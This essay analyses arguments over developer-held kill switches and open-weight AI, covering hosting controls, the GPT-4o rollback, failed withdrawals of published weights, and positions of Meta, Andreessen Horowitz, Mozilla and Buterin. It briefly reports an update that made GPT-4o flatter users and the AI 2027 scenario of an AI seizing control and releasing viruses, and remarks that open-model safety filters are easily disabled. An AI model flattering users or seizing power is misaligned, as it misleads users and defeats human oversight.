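# Open-source and decentralization arguments against developer-held AI kill switches

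## What a developer can switch off, and what publishing the weights gives up

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can cut off one customer, restore an earlier version, or shut the model down for everyone. This technical ability to stop a model for some or all of its users is the developer's kill switch. If the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it has no such switch over other people's copies.

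People have long disputed whether that is a loss or a protection. Meta's leadership, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) have argued for wide distribution. Many AI safety researchers have argued against it, at least for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Money is at stake on every side. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they run themselves, and Nvidia sells the chips that everyone needs, including people who run downloaded models.

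### Weights, inference and hosting

A model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly, example by example, until the model produces useful output. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). To produce an answer afterwards, a computer loads the weights and uses them to calculate an output from the user's text, a process called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run inference without the developer.

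The files can be small enough to run on a home computer. VibeVoice-Large, a Microsoft model that turns text into speech and can copy a voice from a short recording, takes up 17.6 gigabytes and runs on a good consumer graphics card. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes misuse of the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups, because running and adapting those models takes money and skill.

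With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents from a cloud company. Users send text to the model through a chat page or an API (which lets other software send requests) and get text back. With an open-weight model, the developer uploads the weights to a model repository such as Hugging Face, and anyone can copy, run and modify them.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from no outside access at all, through chat applications and APIs, to weights released with all the code and data. At one of the middle levels, customers can fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples, without receiving the weights. The kill switch depends on whether outsiders can download the weights, because the model can then run on anyone's machines rather than only the developer's.

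### What a host can do

A host has a good many powers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a position paper against publishing the weights of frontier models, count monitoring, limits on the rate of use, detection of unusual activity, investigation of abuse and updates to safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks). Four powers amount to switching something off:

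- The host can stop inference, so that every request fails.
- It can suspend an account, so that one customer's requests fail and everyone else's go through.
- It can roll the model back to an earlier version.
- It can withdraw the model for good. If the model then runs for nobody, the withdrawal is a recall.

A rollback in the spring of 2025 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw an update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and feed their anger. OpenAI finished installing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, which immediately reduced the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because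 the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users had to do nothing. OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good, so the ability to reverse the update limited the damage more than the testing did.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss-120b weights in August 2025. People download that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it had turned out to have the same fault as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch.

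Withdrawal can also be partial. In October 2025 Google removed its Gemma 3 model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her. Google kept the model available through its API, as VentureBeat reported. Gemma is an open-weight model, so anyone who had the files could also keep running it.

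### What remains after publication

A developer that has published a model's weights can still stop issuing updates, put later versions under a different license and ask download sites to remove the files. These steps affect future versions or how new users find the model, but not copies that already exist.

A downloaded model that receives no further updates keeps working exactly as it did on the day of the download. This independence becomes a problem when the developer releases a fix because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer cannot make anyone install it.

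New license conditions apply to new versions of a model, and even the original conditions can be enforced only through legal action. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade. Such a breach may give Meta a legal claim, but it does not stop the models from running.

Removing a model from download sites is more effective than critics sometimes acknowledge. Bengio and colleagues call it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who will not look elsewhere. Determined users will, and sometimes there is no download site that could be asked to remove the model. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications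 agency, used that release as its example of this kind of distribution in a 2024 report on open weights.

In 2025 Microsoft tried to withdraw a speech model it had published, but copies are still available. Its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), announced the model on August 25. Eleven days later, on September 5, Microsoft wrote there that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. The weights of the large version disappeared from Microsoft's account at about the same time. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror, run by a third party, still offers those weights, taken from a duplicate that the studio says another user uploaded a day before the withdrawal. It also offers the deleted code, which volunteers restored. The studio adds that Microsoft's original license, which is very permissive, remains in force.

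A switch built into the download, such as a program that requests permission from the developer's server before each run, would sit in the software around the weights, and the user controls that software. Casper and colleagues call safety filters shipped alongside open models trivial to disable. A simple permission check would presumably be no harder to disable.

### One shutdown order, two cases

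Suppose a developer receives a valid order to stop a model everywhere, and 1,000 organizations use it. They might all be customers of the hosted version, or they might each have downloaded the weights and be running the model themselves.

| What the developer does | Hosted model, 1,000 customers | Published model, 1,000 downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stops inference on the machines it controls | All 1,000 lose the model, within hours or a day | All 1,000 copies keep running |
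| Removes the files from public sites | There are no public files | New downloads from those sites end; copies and mirrors elsewhere stay |
| Contacts the users | It has a list of accounts | It has no reliable list and can only appeal in public |
| Checks that the model has stopped | Its own records show whether any requests still get answers | It cannot see what the copies are doing |

If the weights have been published, the order has full effect on the developer but almost none on anyone else. Even if the public appeal persuaded 990 organizations to delete their copies and only ten kept theirs, any of those ten could supply the model to the other 990 again, or to a stranger. Toh and Jain add that the original files would by then be only part of the problem, since people will have fine-tuned the model, merged it with others, compressed it and put the results online under new names.

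Cloud companies, and whoever can give them orders, may be able to go further than the developer. Many of the 1,000 organizations will rent their computers, and the NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal measures such as takedown requests are easier to apply. But the cloud companies would have to recognize the model among everything else their customers run.

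Even for a hosted model, the order does not reach weights that a thief has already taken. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers. Stopping inference also leaves the weights on the developer's disks, so the developer can start the model again. This is useful after a repair but less reassuring to someone who distrusts the developer.

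Developers lose control over open-weight models largely because users can run them locally, so better engineering of releases cannot simply remove the problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) repeats five properties of open weights that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues listed in 2024: broader access, easier customization, the ability to run and adapt a model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor use. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records away from the developer, and for the same reason the developer cannot see what the hospital does with the model or make it stop.

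### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

People in this debate often say "open source" when they mean open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more in its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, it may keep them private but must still describe them.

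Publishing the weights alone does not meet this standard. Meta's Llama models fall short because their license has restrictions and Meta did not disclose how it chose the training data. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nevertheless argued for "open source AI" in July 2024, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* noted that autumn.

The distinction makes no difference to the kill switch, because the developer cannot recall a copy once someone has the weights and a program to run them. It does affect claims about independence, since people who hold only the weights can run and alter the model for as long as they like but cannot reproduce it from scratch. To get a new model, they must wait for the developer to release one or find the money and data to train their own.

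### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement over kill switches comes from treating three questions as one: whether a switch should exist, who should hold it, and whether it can cut off a single user or only all users at once. A person's answer to one need not settle the others.

Whoever runs a hosted model can stop the machines, so the model has a switch almost by default, and some legislators have drafted bills that would require operators to have that ability. The developer of an open-weight model decides whether to keep a switch only once, on the day of release. Publishing the weights is irreversible, while a company that withholds them can still publish them later, so the two decisions are unequal even for someone who thinks the arguments are evenly matched.

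Developers hold the switch today mostly because they control the machines. Someone can support keeping frontier weights private without wanting developers to hold the switch. Toh and Jain, for example, oppose public downloads of the most capable models, but they would rather have independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets access. They consider self-regulation fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. Who formally holds the switch may also matter less than who can pressure the holder. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after a senator complained, though no order required it to.

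A host can cut off one user without affecting the others only if it knows who its users are. When the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic in June 2026 from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company disabled both for everyone and argued that it had no choice (Fortune, 2026). A more selective switch would need identity checks and records of use. Toh and Jain ask for both at the top level of capability, but some people download models precisely to avoid them. A host could also abuse a selective switch to cut off a single newspaper or rival firm, which would lose it little revenue and may attract little notice. Cutting off everybody loses the host its revenue and makes headlines, so it has reason to do this rarely, but when it does, users who did nothing wrong lose the model too.

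Advocates of open weights argue that nobody should be able to switch off AI on which a whole society depends, because companies and governments will eventually misuse that power. They consider copies that nobody can recall the surest check on it. Opponents expect that developers will eventually release a model that does serious harm, and that a society that has given up every means of withdrawing the model will have to live with it permanently.

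## The power-concentration argument: Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla

The case for giving up the kill switch is mainly a case about power. Its advocates have made it since 2023 in essays, open letters and submissions to governments, each with a different emphasis, and none of them spells out every step. Put together from their texts, the argument has five premises:

1. Whoever can switch off AI that other people depend on has power over those people.
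2. Few firms will hold such switches, and governments can direct those firms.
3. Law, contract and competition do not reliably check that power.
4. Publishing a model's weights removes it.
5. What society loses by giving up recall costs less than what it gains.

If the first three premises are true, a few firms, and the governments with authority over them, will have unchecked power over everyone who relies on their models. The argument's proposed remedy is publication, and premise 5 is that the benefits of publication outweigh its drawbacks. Someone can accept the first three premises and still oppose publication because they think its drawbacks are too great or that a better law would remove the danger.

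Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest early statement of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their developers.

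### Dependence as power

Mark Zuckerberg made the plainest case for premise 1 in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that many organizations do not want to depend on a model whose provider can change it, alter the terms of use or stop serving them altogether. He drew on Meta's own experience of depending on Apple, whose phones connect Meta's apps to many of their users. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build.

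A provider can profit from having a kill switch without using it. The power in premise 1 depends on how hard it is for users to leave, which varies a great deal between them. A bank that has spent a year fitting its software to one model will accept a higher price or an unwelcome rule rather than lose the model, but a student who asks a chatbot for recipes can move to another in a minute.

Other advocates worry about different powers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argued in talks and interviews that a handful of companies on the American West Coast should not control those assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs more than a handful of newspapers. A company that influenced people through its assistant would lose that influence by switching the assistant off.

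Howard worried most about the access that a company keeps for itself. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, as OpenAI offered with ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it for anything they like. If AI becomes very powerful, so will they, and Howard thought that such large gaps in power had historically ended in violence and subjugation.

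Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's ability to cut off access to that model. It also weakens the influence that troubled LeCun, since users can retrain their copies to answer differently. But it closes the gap Howard described only if the published model is as good as the one the company uses internally.

### Few firms, and governments behind them

In comments to the White House in 2025, Mozilla wrote that a handful of dominant companies were positioned to control major AI systems. Howard had argued that this would happen because companies can use AI to build better AI, and their own staff can do so faster than customers because they work with the weights directly. Popular products also attract users, whose data improve the products. A license requirement would then be one more obstacle for newcomers.

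His own figures partly count against this argument. He put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at roughly $100 million and thought that hundreds of companies could still afford it at more than ten times that price. He also expected thieves to copy the weights whatever the law required. He was therefore predicting a world in which rich or unscrupulous organizations have powerful AI that ordinary people lack. That would be a serious inequality, but a different one from a few firms holding all the switches. If he was right about theft, a developer's switch would fail against the people a government would most want to stop.

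The advocates also disagree about the role of governments. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen feared that large AI companies would exploit exaggerated claims of danger to obtain what he called a government-protected cartel (quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*). In his account the companies steer the government, nearly the reverse of premise 2. Howard feared the licensing board, which he thought could become the most powerful group in the world because it would decide who may build the technology.

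Zuckerberg came closer to premise 2 in his August 10, 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, which counts government tyranny and surveillance among the risks of AI. But he did not discuss the simplest case, in which an official orders a company to cut off its users, even though a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to disable two models only two months earlier.

One of Zuckerberg's proposals would add to the government's power. He wants leading developers to give the US government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it technical staff, so that officials can repair critical systems before attackers get a comparable model. He would also consider letting the government use advanced systems for a while before others can. This may well make critical systems safer. But his main fear is unequal access to advanced AI, and this plan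 would regularly give the government better access than anyone else outside the companies.

### Why other checks might fail

The advocates say the least about premise 3, although the case for irrevocable publication depends heavily on it. If courts, contracts or rival suppliers can stop a host from abusing its position, society can be protected from that abuse and still keep the ability to recall a model.

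Howard's distrust of regulators is the closest thing to an argument here. He wrote that officials who do not understand AI defer to the industry, and that people who want power will seek positions in the agencies that grant it. Yet he also favored liability for people who cause harm with AI, rules for high-risk applications and mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. The two positions are compatible if courts can deal with a fraudster who uses a chatbot but not with a company whose AI has made it more powerful than the state, and Howard did imagine groups that powerful. The reasoning is less persuasive when applied to the hosts of 2026, which lawmakers and courts can still reach.

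Andreessen did not share the premise about competition, because he thought competition would restrain the large companies as long as governments did not protect them from it. He saw open models as one of several groups of competitors, and he wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

Andreessen Horowitz's later policy work continues in that direction. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), who work for the firm, cite research which found that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. These price estimates do not show whether a closed provider could get away with cutting off a customer, which depends on how quickly the customer could move elsewhere. On switching, Ramaswamy and Perault repeat the Open Source Initiative's advice that public agencies should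 demand interoperable systems so that they can change suppliers without losing their data. Agencies can demand the same of a company that hosts its own models.

Zuckerberg, too, relies heavily on competition. He wants several frontier developers whose models have different values and can check one another. But if competing hosts are enough, nobody has to give up recall. His best reply is that rival hosts in the same country are subject to the same government. A customer whom one company treats badly can switch to another, but has no alternative when a government order covers the whole industry. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger against governments than against individual companies, and the advocates would have done better to argue it that way.

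### What publication takes away

Few people dispute the technical part of premise 4. Ramaswamy and Perault add a legal argument for lawmakers. They argue that open-source licenses are irrevocable by definition, so a law requiring developers to revoke them would effectively ban open source.

The point holds for models under true open-source licenses. The two authors, however, say in a footnote that they use "open" for a wide range of approaches, some of which come with conditions. Meta's Llama license, for example, allows Meta to terminate the agreement with a user who breaks it. Meta could therefore fulfill a duty to revoke, though doing so would stop few copies.

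The same text contains a harder problem for premise 4. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. This alarms them because, in their view, whoever supplies the models on which others build can influence the direction of the technology and the values embedded in it. If so, publishing the weights removes the switch but leaves the publisher with a slower kind of influence, which may be considerable if most of the world builds on its work and waits for its next release.

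Zuckerberg's August essay raises a different doubt, because much of what he proposes does not involve publishing models. "Delivering superintelligence to everyone" (superintelligence being AI that exceeds human ability) mostly means a personal agent from Meta that works around the clock for its user. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Meta also promises a private mode in which it cannot read what a user tells the agent. But because Meta would host the agent, it could still cut off a user's access by closing the account, even in private mode.

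Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes this objection briefly, arguing that access to an agent from one of the world's largest platforms is not the same as control over AI. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future went further. He agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

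### The price of losing recall

Zuckerberg uses thought experiments to argue that wide access is worth the risk. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when the other side was right. If everyone had such a lawyer, he reasons, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, he argues, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

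The lawyer is an easier case than a hospital whose computers come under attack at night, because a courtroom has a judge, rules and a chance for each side to answer the other before any decision. The hospital has none of these, and it may not have installed last month's security updates. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and so will get more out of the same model. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies less on defenders gaining this advantage automatically and wants to speed up defensive technologies deliberately.

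Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He asks for humility because history offers few precedents, and he would control dangerous materials rather than knowledge. He writes that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. This plan is sensible for a hosted model, but once a model has been published, a change of strategy affects only later releases. The plan then works only if the first harmful example is small enough to learn from.

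Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. Platformer objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of who has the technology, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control it. If users cannot control a model, having ten million copies of it is no improvement on having one. Against this, Zuckerberg expects many agents, each loyal to its own user, to keep one another in check, and he thinks billions of people will adopt such agents only if developers have first made them trustworthy. The second claim is doubtful, because people have adopted plenty of products long before anyone established that they were safe.

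Howard was more cautious about the risks. He accepted that some people would use open models to hurt others and wrote that open source was no silver bullet. He preferred it mainly because he thought most people are not malicious and a society in which experts everywhere have the best tools will notice and respond to threats sooner. Some people object that publication is irreversible. He replied that centralization may be too, because organizations that become vastly more powerful than everyone else will not give that power back. Citizens under enough surveillance, he argued, may be unable to take it from them even by force.

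This is the most interesting argument in the early literature because it weighs two kinds of permanence against each other. Copies of a released model persist for a technical reason, whereas an entrenched company or licensing board lasts only as long as its political and economic support. Legislatures have broken up monopolies and repealed licensing schemes, though sometimes only after decades. Howard could answer that no earlier monopoly owned a technology like AI, but nobody can yet confirm that AI will be so different.

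Mozilla claimed less. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun and others signed in the autumn of 2023, grants that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. The signatories answer that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst." Most of the weight there rests on the word "only." One could agree with every sentence and still want to keep the weights of the two or three most capable models private. (Mozilla added a sharper argument in 2026, that a developer's switch binds only the developer's own customers.)

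Ramaswamy and Perault defend premise 5 by focusing on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. They point out that the NTIA's 2024 report recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. The agency was judging the models of 2024, and its advice to keep monitoring left open the possibility of restrictions later.

### The letter of July 24, 2026

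In July 2026, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla all signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter to American policymakers. They were among the 25 organizations that signed Nvidia's copy on the first day. Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released one of the most capable, Kimi K3, eight days before the letter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which also connected it with the government's recent action against Claude Fable 5.

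Much of the letter concerns prosperity, including cheaper AI for small firms, more competition and American leadership. On safety, the signatories first concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because the original developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They do not claim that licenses, filters or takedown requests would bring back a bad model, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response to this drawback.

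They give two reasons. The first is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. The second is that closing a model does not make it safe, because people can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, meaning that its breakdown stops everything that depends on it.

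That second reason is a version of the power-concentration argument in which customers suffer because their host has an outage or a break-in, not because it abuses its switch. This makes the argument easier to accept, since everyone agrees that servers fail, but it leaves out much of what Howard and Zuckerberg feared. The letter's signatories mention that customers do not want a single provider to lock them in, but they do not discuss a company that cuts off a customer on purpose or a government that orders it to. They may have left this out because they were writing to a government whose help they wanted.

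Having many copies of a model protects against some failures better than others. If a host's data center burns down, a hospital with its own copy can keep using the model. But if a popular open-weight model has a flaw that makes it write insecure code, every copy has that flaw. The Qwen family has been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, so such a flaw there would turn up in many places. To avoid single points of failure, society needs several independently built models as well as many copies of one, and hosted models from rival companies can supply some of that variety.

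The letter's conclusion is also more modest than its tone. The signatories oppose both a ban on open weights and reliance "solely" on closed models. They recommend keeping frontier-scale models for problems that need them and using smaller, specialized ones for the rest. A company can agree with all of this and never publish the weights of its best model, which helps explain why Google and OpenAI signed within days although both mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but it stated in a reply three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

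The table compares the texts against the five premises. "Argued" means the author gives reasons for the premise, "stated" means the author asserts it with little support, and "assumed" means the argument needs the premise but the author does not state it.

| Text | 1. A switch is power | 2. Few firms, under governments | 3. Other checks fail | 4. Publication removes the power | 5. Worth the loss of recall |
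|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, 2023 | Argued, mostly about full access | Argued, though his costs suggest many firms | Argued against regulators | Assumed | Argued |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Assumed | Stated, with firms steering governments | Rejected for free competition | Assumed | Stated |
| Mozilla, 2023 | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Stated, with risks conceded |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 to 2026 | Argued in 2024 | Stated | Assumed | Stated in 2024; his 2026 plan relies partly on hosting | Argued |
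| Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026 | Stated as lock-in | Stated for firms only | Assumed | Argued from licenses | Argued from marginal risk |
| Microsoft and other signatories, 2026 | Stated as lock-in | Stated for firms only | Assumed | Conceded as a risk | Argued from defense and points of failure |

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has been the most prominent advocate of open weights and also the least consistent. It launched its Llama models in February 2023 and published the weights of several versions. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), this gave Meta influence over the industry while its rivals earned more by selling access. Zuckerberg's commitment was conditional even when he wrote his July 2024 essay. He had said in an interview that spring that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it became irresponsible.

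A year later he included that reservation in Meta's official statement of purpose, *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He still wanted everyone to have the technology, but he no longer promised that everyone would get the weights.

Meta had meanwhile hired a new research team and begun to favor models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to Jewish World Review. The first result was Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 without publishing the weights. On August 10 the company partly changed course again with Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark.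 It also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg says that Meta will resume releasing "some" open-source models, and that its board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. He presents this as a limit on his own authority, and it may be one, although he notes in the same passage that he still controls Meta.

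These reversals bear on premise 4. Nobody can recall the Llama files, so the people who hold them are as independent as they were in 2024, but the model they have dates from that year. Between April and August 2026, anyone who wanted Meta's newest model had to use it on Meta's terms. A company can stop releasing new models, so a check on concentrated power that depends on one company's continuing goodwill is weaker than the advocates' language suggests. Other publishers can fill the gap, and in 2026 many of the strongest were Chinese.

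### Interests on every side

Most of the people in this debate stand to gain if their side wins. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money largely predicts its position. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in the summer of 2026, and cheap open models could reduce their profits, but OpenAI still signed the letter.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the US government, discloses the firm's stake by describing it as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider measures that affect technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence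 Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Another investor, Emergence, explains in *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* that some of its companies will build closed products and that it wants founders to have a choice. Mozilla has a nonprofit parent, but it also has an AI company and a venture fund.

Meta's interest has shifted. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. Analysts suggested a further motive, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta had no cloud service through which to offer its models, so it benefited if those companies hosted Llama for their customers. Once Meta had a model it hoped to charge for, it did not release the weights. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, when its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.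 Nolan suggests the company was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors.

The letter's signatories defend distillation as a legitimate technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with theft. This request has little to do with safety. Companies behind the leaders have an obvious reason to want it granted, because distillation lets them learn from the leaders' models.

Both sides have used such facts as if they settled the matter. Mozilla (2024) wrote that behind the closed companies' fears of misuse lay "a clear agenda to stifle competition," and critics of the open-weight companies likewise accuse them of hiding commercial motives. But a motive can explain why someone makes an argument without showing that the argument is wrong. Nvidia would sell more chips in a world of open weights, and Anthropic would lose sales to open models, but neither fact shows whether a few hosted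 models are dangerous points of failure or whether open models help someone build a weapon. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* argues that signing the letter was selfish and also good for consumers, because the signatories and consumers both gain when no two companies dominate the market.

A source's interests matter more when readers have to take its claims on trust. If Meta reports that its own tests found a model safe to publish, outsiders may be unable to repeat those tests before publication, and Meta's wish to publish is a reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic's warnings about models it has not released call for the same caution. The signatories' admission that published weights cannot be recalled is more credible because it was inconvenient for them to make.

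A company's interests are also a fair guide to what it will do next. Even if premises 1 to 3 are all correct, Meta could stop publishing open weights once that becomes too expensive. Anyone who relies on open weights as a lasting check on power therefore has to ask who will pay for the next model and what they expect in return.

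## Defensive acceleration: safety through defense and shared control

Vitalik Buterin shares Zuckerberg's fear that a few organizations will control advanced AI, but he does not expect wide distribution alone to keep people safe. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without having to trust a central authority. He doubted that profit-seeking companies would choose those technologies unprompted. He called his program d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential (some technologies should advance faster than others).

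His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), includes a design for a switch that could stop most of the world's large-scale AI computing. The switch differs from a developer's in who would hold it and what they could do with it, so it conflicts less with his opposition to central control than it may seem to.

### Why Buterin fears a single controller

Even despotic rulers used to have limited reach, because they could not watch everybody and depended on distant officials who did not always obey. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb: "the sky is high, the emperor is far away." Modern transport has made distant places easier to reach, and AI could now watch everybody. Buterin noted in 2023 that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, dominate a whole country.

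Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Buterin credits people who refused with preventing nuclear wars. An army of robots would remove the need for human obedience, and opponents of the government might have nowhere to hide and regroup, so a bad regime could last indefinitely. This danger is far worse than a supplier raising its prices, but more speculative.

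Good intentions do not reassure Buterin. He saw many plans to save the world that relied on a small group using extreme and opaque power wisely. OpenAI's board had just tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had refused to explain itself until employees threatened to leave. In *d/acc* he adds Covid as an example of how central authorities can create dangers as well as guard against them. Governments had funded research that may have caused the pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

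Buterin also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by one group. A majority chose the delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His respondents are hardly representative of the public, but the results suggest that some people who distrust monopolies would accept a general stop.

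Buterin doubts that many competing AIs would stay balanced, a more awkward point for other advocates of open weights. Ethereum, for example, runs on several independently written programs so that a fault in one cannot bring down the network. The most popular program's share fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He points out that many markets tend toward monopoly, and he thinks an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals permanently.

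### What he wants built first

Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. Mountains helped the Swiss and the highland peoples of Southeast Asia stay independent of stronger neighbors, while people on the open steppe had no such protection. Where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody powerful offers to protect them and then stays in charge. Better defenses, of which he has four kinds in mind, would therefore reduce the demand for a protector.

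| Field | Example of an attack | Defenses Buterin favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A war cuts off supplies and communications | Sturdier infrastructure, local production, satellite internet of the kind Ukraine uses |
| Biological | Someone releases an engineered virus | Clean indoor air, early detection, vaccines that clinics can make locally |
| Cyber | Someone breaks into a computer system | Isolating programs from one another, mathematical proof that code does what it should |
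| Informational | Someone spreads a scam or false story | Personal AI that spots scams, and Community Notes on X, which displays corrections that users of opposing views approve |

He separates the last two by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone recognizes password theft as an attack, but voters may disagree about whether something is propaganda or news.

The biological case is the most developed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin answers *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI that has gained control of the world releases a dozen engineered viruses and kills nearly everyone. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. If people learned immediately that they were infected and stayed home, that might cut it by another factor of three,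 and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system might cut it by a further 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. A measles patient infects perhaps 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction in transmission would bring even measles to that threshold or below it. But Buterin's range is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and at the low end measles would still spread. His factors for the three protections are rough guesses, and they multiply fully only if nearly everyone has all three.

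These defenses have a major advantage over a developer's kill switch, which can affect only a hosted model. An air filter in a school removes a virus whether its maker got help from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

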